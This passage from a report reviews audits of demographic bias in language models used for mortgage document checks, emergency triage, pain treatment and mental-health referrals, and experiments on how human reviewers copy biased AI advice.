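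These gaps probably overstate what a lender would see. The prompt gave the area's minority share as a percentage, which is much more direct than an address. It left out the credit score, so the models had little other information to use. All four models are small, and the researchers submitted the prompts in a format that most of them had not been trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. The study is better evidence that neighbourhood data can change a decision, and that anti-bias instructions can fail, than of how often either happens in practice.

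### Reading a borrower's bank statements

More lenders would probably use a language model to check a bank statement than to approve a loan from a dozen facts. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this kind of checking, with questions that loan officers had put to a real chatbot, such as whether the payroll deposits match the employer named on the application. The researchers came from Columbia University and Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company that helped fund the work. They wrote 188 test cases and used artificial bank statements modelled on 300 real ones.

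Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a completely correct answer in 77.1% of cases. Its main weakness was listing transactions that didn't belong, for example because it assumed every wire transfer was international. If Gemini got a question wrong for one set of documents, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the same question wrong for another set, so asking it again would catch few mistakes.

The researchers developed a method called CRIT to reduce these errors. The model lists every transaction that might be relevant and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, where 5 means including it requires no assumptions. The software then discards everything below 5. With CRIT, Gemini's share of completely correct answers rose to 80.5%. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for incomplete lists, rose from 80.8% to 83.6%. But Gemini now missed a relevant transaction on 3.3% of the list questions, up from none.

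In a separate experiment, Toles and colleagues added a deposit to a bank statement and changed only the sender's name. They asked which deposits "could be of foreign origin". Across seven models, the answer included the deposit 15.7% of the time when the sender had an English name and 74.0% of the time when the name was Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. CRIT reduced the average gap from 58.3 to 33.1 points, but the results varied by model:

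| Model | Completely correct answers, before and after CRIT | Gap in foreign flags, before and after CRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1%, 80.5% | 66 points, 32 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8%, 77.5% | 42 points, 0 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.0%, 75.2% | 74 points, 42 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.4%, 58.7% | 58 points, 58 points |

The models flagged senders with non-English names more often in every case where a gap remained. The script a name was written in explains much of the difference. Before CRIT, models flagged 92.4% of deposits when the name was in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but 52.9% when the same names were in Latin letters. A name in Chinese characters on a US bank statement may be weak evidence that the money came from abroad. The same name in Latin letters is much weaker evidence, since millions of US residents have such names.

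With CRIT, GPT-5.5 flagged none of the deposits from people, whatever their names, which removed the gap. But the experiment included only deposits with no other sign of foreign origin, so it doesn't show whether the model would still flag money that did come from abroad.

The Close's *New Mortgage AI Test Finds Errors, Raising Questions for Agents and Lenders* (2026) notes that the testing didn't measure loan denials or prices, and that it used general-purpose models, not lenders' own systems. A wrong flag is more likely to lead to extra questions or a manual review than to a denial, but a buyer with a deadline could still lose the house because of a week's delay.

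### Whether lenders can keep identity out of the file

Identity is easier to withhold from a model in lending than in hiring because most of the relevant information is numerical. A lender can send the applicant's income, debts, credit score and loan-to-value ratio without a name and lose nothing that predicts repayment. GPT-4 Turbo's rates when race was withheld suggest that this can work. Lenders also have long experience scoring applicants without using race.

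Identity information is harder to remove from the complete file. The standard US mortgage application includes demographic information, which lenders collect to check for discrimination but are not allowed to use in the decision. If a lender gives the whole file to a document-reading model, the input may include the applicant's race. The property's address also reveals the neighbourhood, but it has to stay in the file because the lender needs it to value the house.

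Removing the applicant's name from a bank statement still leaves the names of relatives who sent money, along with employers, shops and places of worship. A lender that needs to know where a deposit came from can't just delete the sender's name. It could replace each name with a code and keep a separate record of which senders match people on the application, but this would take more work than blanking one field.

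Borrowers also write to lenders, so their dialect and writing style can act as identity cues. Customer support is one of the most common uses of AI in the Cambridge survey, so AI may already reach more people through support than through automated underwriting. Writing style had only a small effect in Priest's study, which is the closest evidence, but that study used complaints about financial companies rather than requests for credit. A chatbot that gave some borrowers vaguer answers or steered them towards more expensive loans could harm them before they submitted an application that could be audited.

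### The five comparison questions for lending

1. How many decisions do the models touch? US lenders reported about 10 million home loan applications in 2023, but nobody has counted how many involve a language model. Models probably read documents and answer borrowers' questions far more often than they recommend a decision.

2. How large is the gap, and which group does it favour? With race stated, GPT-4 Turbo favoured White applicants by 8.5 points on approvals in 2024. Names produced a gap of 1.3 points in the same direction, and newer tests with names found none. Small models given neighbourhood data favoured White areas by up to 20.6 points. The largest gaps in recent commercial models concern flags on deposits, where they favour senders with English names. Human lenders show little or no difference in price for equally risky borrowers, while the evidence on access is mixed. The noise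 floor for rewording a loan file is unknown.

3. How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it? A higher rate can cost tens of thousands of dollars, although a borrower may be able to refinance later. A denial or a long delay can cost someone a particular house, and a later approval won't bring it back. The largest gaps on approvals and rates fell on applicants with weak credit, who probably have the fewest other offers.

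4. How likely is anyone to notice? Borrowers rarely know what rate someone else was offered. Public data on US mortgage applications let outsiders compare lenders' denial rates by race, which has no equivalent in hiring, but these data can't reveal how a model read a bank statement. About two-thirds of the firms in the Cambridge survey did not monitor their AI for bias.

5. How can the person get the decision corrected? A refused applicant in the United States should receive specific reasons, and can dispute a wrong figure or try another lender. This helps only if the reasons are accurate, and a model that answers "other" or invents a credit problem gives the applicant nothing useful to challenge. A borrower who has to explain a deposit because of the sender's name has not been refused anything, and may never learn why the question came up.

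## Language models in healthcare

Withholding identity from a model makes less sense in medicine than in lending, because good care often depends on a patient's age or sex. A language model that advises doctors therefore needs some information about the patient's identity, but it is hard to tell whether the model uses that information well.

### Where the models enter care

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 of them in January and February 2026. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports how many already use AI for each of these tasks:

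| Task | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visits | 21% | 28% |
| Summarising a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of doctors use AI in their practices. In the survey, 72% used at least one of 17 listed tools, and another 9% were unsure which tools their practice offered. The survey counts every kind of AI, including some diagnostic software that reads scans without a language model.

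Doctors use AI mostly for paperwork and reading. Only about one in six uses it for diagnosis, the task that most research on bias examines. But these other tasks can affect care too. If a chart summary leaves out an earlier heart problem, the next doctor may not know about it, and a summary of research may determine which drug the patient gets. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes how a model given a patient's identity can add assumptions about their lifestyle or whether they take medicines as prescribed, even if its final answer stays the same. If such an assumption were included in a patient's notes, it would remain there for later readers.

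Language models also have uses in healthcare that the table doesn't show. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that hospitals are piloting them for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Insurers can use them to check whether a requested treatment meets the conditions for coverage, and doctors can use them to write the request. Among doctors who considered automated requests relevant to their work, 43% already used them or expected to by the end of 2026. None of the audits described below tested a coverage decision, so the effect of identity on those decisions is unknown.

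Patients also ask chatbots directly. In the AMA survey, 30% of doctors thought most of their patients probably used AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them about it. About a third of the doctors would rarely or never want a patient to use AI to interpret new symptoms before a visit. These figures are doctors' guesses and preferences, not measurements of what patients do.

### When identity should change the advice

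Suppose a 28-year-old man comes to an emergency department with pain in the lower right abdomen, nausea and a mild fever. Appendicitis is the obvious concern. The table shows what should happen to a model's advice if one detail about the patient changes and the symptoms stay the same.

| Change | Should the advice change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is a woman | Yes | An ectopic pregnancy or a twisted ovary could cause the same pain, so she needs a pregnancy test |
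| The patient is pregnant | Yes | A CT scan would expose the fetus to radiation, so ultrasound or MRI usually comes first |
| The patient is 78 | Yes | Inflamed bowel pouches, bowel cancer and a leaking aorta become more likely |
| The patient is Black instead of White | No | Race doesn't alter the likely causes or the urgency |
| The patient has a high income | No | The need for a scan is the same |
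| The patient is homeless | Only the plan for discharge | The diagnosis is the same, but the patient needs somewhere to recover |

A patient's ancestry is sometimes relevant to a diagnosis. Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, is more common in people with African, Mediterranean, Middle Eastern or Indian ancestry, so a doctor might reasonably consider it sooner in these patients. But race is only a rough guide to that risk, and a blood test shows directly whether a patient has the disease.

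Medicine has also used race where it should not have. Laboratories estimate kidney function from a patient's age, sex and blood level of a waste product. A formula from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which made the kidneys look healthier. The adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate of 18 to almost 21. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so this patient would have had to get sicker first. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that keeps age and sex but drops race.

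A language model may have learned from decades of text written before outdated racial rules in medicine were corrected. *Same child, different risk* cites a study by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial models from 2023 repeated debunked claims about racial differences. This problem would be hard to detect with a name-swapping test, because a model can state an outdated racial rule without being told anyone's race.

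### Why a difference is harder to judge

Medical advice should sometimes differ with a patient's identity, whereas in a hiring audit the two versions of a CV should get the same answer. A woman with abdominal pain should get different advice from a man, so a model that treated them identically would advise her badly. In hiring, "yes" is always the better answer for the applicant, but more care is not always better for a patient. An unnecessary scan or hospital admission has risks and costs money, and a needless psychiatric referral can distract from the real illness.

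The simplest way to deal with this is to use only cases in which identity should not matter. Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy-related visits and removed other sex-linked cases from their comparisons. Other researchers compare each version of a case with a control that mentions no identity, or ask doctors what they would have done. Asking doctors is the most informative method and the most expensive, but doctors have biases of their own.

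A model may correctly report that a disease is more common in one group but exaggerate the difference. In *Coding Inequity* (2023), Zack, Lehman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. Of the 50 patients it generated, 49 were Black women. A student who learned from those cases might overlook the disease in other patients.

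Random variation also makes bias harder to measure. *Instability Floors* (2026) used 16 cases and six possible actions to measure how often AI agents for clinical work changed their decisions when nothing in the case had changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that one agent contradicted itself in 2.2% of comparisons about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% of comparisons about caution with controlled drugs. An audit that found 15% of opioid decisions changing with race might therefore have detected only random variation.

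### Early tests of GPT-4

Zack and colleagues also gave GPT-4 19 teaching cases for which the list of likely diagnoses should be the same for every race and sex. They left out lower abdominal pain because its list should differ. They ran each version of a case 25 times, which separates a consistent pattern from a chance result.

Changing the patient's race or sex clearly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in 37% of 19 cases. One patient was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 put that diagnosis first for all White patients but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest, it put gonorrhoea of the throat first. For a patient who was short of breath because of a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety higher if the patient was a woman than if he was a man. Across the 19 cases, it was also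 less likely to recommend advanced imaging for Black patients.

These errors closely match stereotypes and, given the cases chosen, are hard to justify on medical grounds. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is best read as evidence of what a model can learn from medical text.

### The Mount Sinai study of emergency patients

The best-known study comes from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and has two versions that are easy to confuse. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) is a preprint that reports the first round. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* summarises the larger version, which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025.

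| | Preprint, 2024 | Published version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cases | 500 synthetic | 500 real and 500 synthetic |
| Patient profiles | 23, plus a control | 32 |
| Models | 9 | 9 |
| Answers | 432,000 | More than 1.7 million |

In both versions, each model was asked whether the patient's case was urgent, what tests the patient needed, whether the patient needed a mental-health assessment, and whether the patient should go home, stay for observation, or enter a ward or intensive care.

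The published results have the same general pattern as the preprint. Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later review, notes that the patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple testing.

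The preprint shows the size of the differences more clearly. For each model, Omar and colleagues averaged the absolute differences between the groups' scores and the control's, and expressed the result as a percentage of the full scale.

| Question | Average shift, least to most affected model | Groups that got more of it, all models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% to 2.3% | Black, Native American, homeless, transgender |
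| Testing | 0.3% to 1.2% | High income |
| Admission | 1.0% to 2.4% | Black, Arab, Middle Eastern, homeless, transgender |
| Mental-health assessment | 2.2% to 25.0% | Gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender, homeless |

The effects on urgency, testing and admission were small on average. The groups in the first row were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to get an "urgent" rating. The scores ignore direction, so chance variation can only raise them, and the researchers ran each prompt once. Some of the smallest figures may therefore be mostly noise.

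The effect on mental-health assessments is far too large for that explanation. In one case, a 45-year-old had lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended no assessment for the control patient but recommended one when the patient was gay, bisexual, non-binary or transgender. Two doctors who reviewed such cases saw no clinical reason for it. The same models also recommended an assessment when the patient was heterosexual, so part of the effect may come from mentioning sexual orientation at all. A reader could assume that a note about back pain would include it only for a reason. That can't explain the whole effect, because gay, bisexual and transgender patients got more referrals overall than heterosexual ones.

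The most quoted result of the published version is that some LGBTQIA+ groups got mental-health recommendations six to seven times as often, but accounts differ on what that rate is compared with. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports it as six to seven times more often "than clinically indicated", while the later review compares these patients with other groups. The first comparison measures unnecessary referrals and the second measures a gap between patients, so the number is ambiguous unless the comparison is given.

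Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 of its mental-health recommendations. Its answers attributed 30 of them partly to the patient's identity, often on the grounds that the group was more vulnerable. In hiring, by contrast, the models' explanations never mentioned race or sex. Depression is more common among homeless and LGBTQIA+ people, and a doctor could sensibly take that into account, but it does not explain sending someone with a strained back for a psychiatric assessment.

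### When the direction reverses

Some of the same researchers later found almost the opposite. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 emergency cases of dizziness, each with a neutral version and 33 versions with a description of the patient. They asked 12 models five yes-or-no questions about every version and repeated this ten times, which produced 2,040,000 answers.

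The largest differences were again in mental-health referrals, but this time the models referred marginalised patients less often. Compared with the neutral version, the referral rate was 12.2 percentage points lower for Black transgender women and 7.7 points lower for homeless patients. The models recommended brain scans 4.0 points more often for patients with low incomes, whereas the Mount Sinai study found less testing for them.

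The type of complaint may explain the reversal. Anxiety is a common cause of dizziness, so a model might recommend a mental-health referral for many neutral patients, which leaves room for the rate to fall. Almost nobody with a strained back needs one, so the rate can only rise. This is a guess, and the two studies also used different models and questions. Either way, a hospital can't assume that the direction of a bias found in one published audit applies to other complaints. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that their biases differed on the same task. One of them, Qwen, suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and less pain medication for women.

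In the dizziness study, the differences were largest when the diagnosis was unclear and shrank when the case contained better clinical detail, which could be useful in practice. A model with little medical evidence is apparently influenced more by whatever else is in the text.

### How a patient's wording changes the advice

Some patients make typing errors, some write hesitantly and some exaggerate, and these habits can vary with sex, education and first language. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether these habits affect a model's advice. They used patients' questions from an online medical forum and a set of synthetic cancer cases, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. They then altered each message in nine ways meant to keep the medical facts the same.

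Four models, including GPT-4 and one built for medicine, answered the messages. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician or to get a test or other resource. They also resubmitted the unaltered messages to measure how much the answers varied without any change to the text, and subtracted this noise floor from the results. The table gives the results for home care, in percentage points above the noise floor.

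| Change to the message | Advice on home care changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or slangy language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's sex swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | None clear | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only cases where the researchers had a doctor's answer. It is the most worrying because these patients needed care. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only that figure would miss the shift towards home care.

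The changes also affected women more. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Gaps appeared even after the researchers removed every mention of sex and sorted patients by the sex the model guessed. Earlier research links hesitant and colourful language with women writers, so the style of a message may act as a proxy for sex. But extra spaces can't be such a proxy, so their effect suggests that women's cases were closer to the point at which the advice changes.

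A language model wrote the hesitant and dramatic versions and sorted the answers, though the researchers checked samples of both. A dramatic rewrite can slightly change the symptoms described, and a doctor, too, might reasonably respond differently to "chest pain from hell" than to "chest discomfort".

A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared 7,356 judgements from ten doctors with the answers of five newer models. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the average doctor (90.5%). When the cases used dramatic language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

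The researchers then looked only at cases where the doctors' majority view had stayed the same after the rewrite.

| Who gave the advice | Average change in accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 points |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 points |

The doctors' figure makes them look more consistent than they were, because the selection removed the cases where they had changed their minds. The models' figures are still informative, since a rewrite that didn't change most doctors' minds probably didn't change the medical facts.

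In the 2025 study, altered messages led to too little care. In the 2026 study, which tested newer models, most models recommended visits and tests that the doctors thought unnecessary, and rewording often made this worse. Newer models may be more cautious, but the two studies also used different questions and cases. Too much caution is safer for the individual patient than too little, but it could fill clinics with people who don't need to be there.

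### Sex and stigma in newer triage tests

Young and Matthews ran the largest recent test of whether a patient's sex affects how language models triage. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston hospital's emergency records and invented first names because the records had none. In each pair, one version described a man and the other a woman. Five models rated each patient's urgency on a standard scale from 1, for a patient who needs resuscitation, to 5, the least urgent.

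Swapping the patient's sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the urgency ratings, depending on the model, but many of the changes cancelled out. Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in 11.7% of pairs. The woman got the less urgent rating in about 6.7% of all pairs and the man in about 5.0%, a gap of 1.7 points in favour of men. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, with a gap of about 1.8 points in favour of women. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the clearest bias, giving the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 came close to treating men and women equally.

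Random variation explains little of Gemini's result, because its ratings changed in only 0.4% of cases when the researchers repeated them. On average, DeepSeek's ratings matched real hospital admissions about equally well for men and women, so a hospital that compared only those averages would have missed the model's bias.

Other details in a record can affect a model's answers more than race does. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), a history of substance use changed 26% of one model's answers, while describing the patient as Hispanic changed 16%. The pain study above cites another triage audit that found harmful changes in priority for patients with psychiatric histories, homelessness or substance use, but none for race, language or insurance.

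This may be because developers have trained models to be careful about race, while a psychiatric history looks like ordinary medical information, and often is. Substance use can affect which drugs are safe and which infections are likely, so some of these changes may be correct. But human staff have a record of taking such patients less seriously, and a model could have learned to do the same.

### Tests that found little or no effect

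One would most expect a model to inherit bias about pain, because doctors have no objective measure of it and a poor record of treating it fairly. In one emergency department, men and women reported similar pain, but 67% of men got a painkiller, compared with 60% of women. In another study, half of a group of White medical students and trainee doctors believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did gave a Black patient lower pain ratings.

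*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, also by Young and Matthews, tested 17 models in November 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Beam, an open-weight model released the month before. The main test used 50 cases written by a clinician, each ending with the question of whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. The patient was a man or woman of one of four races, identified either by a label or only by a first name and pronouns.

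None of the study's 1,386 comparisons with a White man showed a clear difference after correction for multiple testing. With a less strict correction within each model, six did, and in all six the model favoured Black patients by rating their pain higher or recommending opioids more often. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, nearly every difference in the main test was smaller than a quarter of a point. Changing the patient's identity changed the answer barely more often than repeating the same question did.

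The results for opioids are less precise. The study couldn't rule out gaps of 10 points or more in some comparisons. It also couldn't have detected a gap as small as the one Young and Matthews found for Gemini in triage, so the two results don't contradict each other. The study tested mostly small or inexpensive models, and its prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format.

The recommended dose depended much more on the model than on the patient. One model recommended the high dose for a White man in 6% of its answers, while another did so in 93%. A hospital that checked only for bias between patients could miss that its model recommended too much or too little for everyone.

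In a pilot test, when the case included the patient's own pain score, two of the four models repeated that score every time, regardless of the patient's identity. This fits the finding on dizziness that identity affects the models' advice less when the clinical information is clear, although repeating a score takes little clinical judgement.

Other researchers have also found no effect. An earlier study tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real hospital pain cases, presenting each with every combination of race and sex. Neither trait influenced pain ratings or opioid recommendations. The triage part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* showed no clear effect either. These results are important because most published work does find bias. Young and Matthews cite a review of 24 studies of medical models in which more than 90% reported bias by sex or race. That percentage doesn't measure how large the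 biases were, and researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no bias.

### What is known about real patients

Several of these studies used real medical records, but none followed patients whose care a language model had influenced. Nobody has measured whether a biased recommendation led to a worse outcome, partly because the outcome also depends on whether the clinician followed the advice.

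The closest evidence on real decisions is about people and older software. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trained a language model to copy the triage decisions of human staff and then swapped the patients' sex. Young and Matthews report that, across more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, the model gave the same patient a less urgent score about 2.1% more often as a woman. If the model copies the staff accurately, this approximates their own bias. It is close to the 1.7-point gap for Gemini, so in this comparison Gemini looks about as biased as the people it would assist.

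A risk-scoring program that affected millions of US patients underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a measure of illness. Less money had been spent on their care, so they looked healthier than they were. The program was not a language model, and it needed no information about race to make this error. A matched-pair audit that changed only the patient's race would therefore not have detected the error.

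### The five comparison questions for healthcare

1. How many decisions do the models touch? Probably more than in lending or hiring if notes and research summaries count, since 72% of US doctors in the AMA survey used at least one AI tool. Only 17% used AI for help with diagnosis. US emergency departments handle more than 150 million visits a year, so if all of them used a model with a gap of 1.7 points against women, more than a million women a year would get a less urgent rating than a man with the same record.

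2. How large is the gap, and which group does it favour? It depends on the task. Recent tests of pain treatment found no clear gap by race or sex. In triage, the sex gap was under two points for some models and favoured men or women depending on the model. The largest differences concern mental-health referrals, which rose sharply for LGBTQIA+ and homeless patients in one study and fell for some of the same groups in another. A patient's wording can change advice on home care by 6 to 13 points above the noise floor. Human staff also treat patients differently by race and sex, sometimes by more than the models do.

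3. How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it? The worst cases are worse than anything in hiring or lending, because a patient wrongly told to stay at home can die or suffer permanent damage. Many other errors are mild, such as an extra blood test. A clinician can catch a bad suggestion before it does harm, although some follow biased advice.

4. How likely is anyone to notice? Patients rarely know what advice someone else with the same symptoms would have got. A bad outcome may look like the natural course of the illness. Hospitals do eventually learn many diagnoses, which gives them better data for checking a model than most employers have, but the overall accuracy figures they are likely to monitor can hide an error that falls on one group.

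5. How can the person get the decision corrected? A patient can ask for a second opinion or come back if the symptoms get worse, and can usually appeal against an insurer's refusal. US civil rights law, under a provision called Section 1557, and the rules on medical devices cover some of these tools. Someone who asks a chatbot at home has the least protection, because no clinician sees the answer and a patient who is told not to worry has little reason to ask anyone else.

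## What human reviewers do with the model's advice

Employers, lenders and hospitals often answer concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the decision. In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Other surveys suggest that rejection without human review is more common than this figure implies. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer notices bad advice and doesn't follow it.

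### Where a reviewer could catch the problem

The surest way to catch an output that depends on a person's identity is to compare it with the model's answer for the same person under another name, but reviewers can almost never do this. A recruiter who sees a score of 6 for Emily Walker might find it reasonable and never learn that an identical CV from Ryan Allen would have scored 7.

A reviewer can read the model's reasons, but these rarely mention race or sex even when such cues changed the answer. Explanations don't reliably help with other kinds of error either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

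Reviewers could also check the cases the model marked down, but many never open them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, view about 106 CVs per vacancy from a database of more than 180,000. Software that ranks the CVs therefore has a lot of influence, even if a recruiter makes every final choice.

These checks take time, and Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods. A good tool may also make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had higher-quality AI, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

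### An experiment on screening candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a racially biased assistant. They recruited 528 US adults online and gave them four rounds of CV screening. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him, so in every remaining round the participant chose two men from one group and one from the other.

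Participants received no advice in the first round. In the others, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. One set was neutral, one moderately biased, and one severely biased, which recommended only candidates from one group. The researchers based the moderate bias on how strongly three real embedding models had preferred White candidates, and reversed that bias for some participants.

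The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| Recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
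| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the model's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only a little when it was severe. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, they resisted severe bias slightly more but still followed it about 85% of the time.

Wilson and colleagues looked for factors that weakened the effect. Neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI in recruitment made a clear difference. Before the screening, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people link ideas, in this case race and social status. Choices that went against racial stereotypes were about 13% more common in this group. This often-quoted result is only a trend, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically clear.

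Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severely biased advice changed choices by only 4% on average when it followed a familiar stereotype, such as White men for high-status jobs, but by 49% when it went against the stereotype. This exploratory analysis suggests that people can discount a bias they recognise. That is a concern because the clear race gaps in current hiring models mostly favour Black candidates, a bias few recruiters are likely to be watching for.

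The experiment probably exaggerates how passive real recruiters are. The participants weren't recruiters and faced no consequences for choosing badly. Because the four main candidates were equally good, following the advice was a sensible way to break a tie. The harm appeared only across many choices, though this can be true of real shortlists too. The simulated bias was also much larger than the gaps in most recent audits. If recruiters copy advice this closely, they will pass on a two-point gap at about its original size.

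### Professionals in hiring and banking

Professionals follow advice less closely, but it can still change whom they favour. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

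A third of the professionals got no advice. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest got advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Without advice, they favoured women over men. With the fair model's advice they favoured neither, and with the discriminatory model's advice they favoured men. So reviewers who often override a model can still be influenced by its bias, and a warning doesn't necessarily prevent this.

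In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer rules on when to override a model and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

Half of the professionals worked in banking, so the experiment is relevant to lending, but it used conventional models that produced grades from a few facts. None of the experiments described here tested loan officers using a language model. Real lending also involves more people. The Berlin research institute HIIG found that front-desk staff help applicants avoid mistakes on the form and pass some applications to risk analysts. Each of these employees could correct an error or assume that someone else will.

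### Orders and flags in a medical emergency

The best-known experiment on clinicians and biased advice predates ChatGPT. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. The researchers randomly varied whether he was White or African American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might become violent.

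Some participants received no advice. The rest received advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men. They presented its output either as an order ("you should call for police help") or as a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that the man's identity made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that clinicians called the police more often for the group named first.

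| Advice | African American compared with White | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Biased orders | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Biased flags | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the odds ratios for biased orders differ clearly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African American men in the same situation. Non-experts showed the same pattern, so medical training gave little protection.

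The evidence that flags prevent bias is less certain than the table suggests. Only 79 clinicians saw the biased flags, and the ratio for African American men could plausibly be anywhere from 0.76 to 1.65, a range that includes the ratio for orders. A second analysis gives clearer support, since a biased order to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.82, while a biased flag had no clear effect.

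Good advice also has less influence when it is given as a flag. With the unbiased model, an order multiplied the odds by 2.74 and a flag by 1.57. Flags are not neutral either. *Owning Decisions* points out that descriptive information can still favour particular goals and values. For example, a system that flags the risk of violence but not the risk that a police visit poses to the patient pushes the decision towards calling the police.

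### Doctors and newer language models

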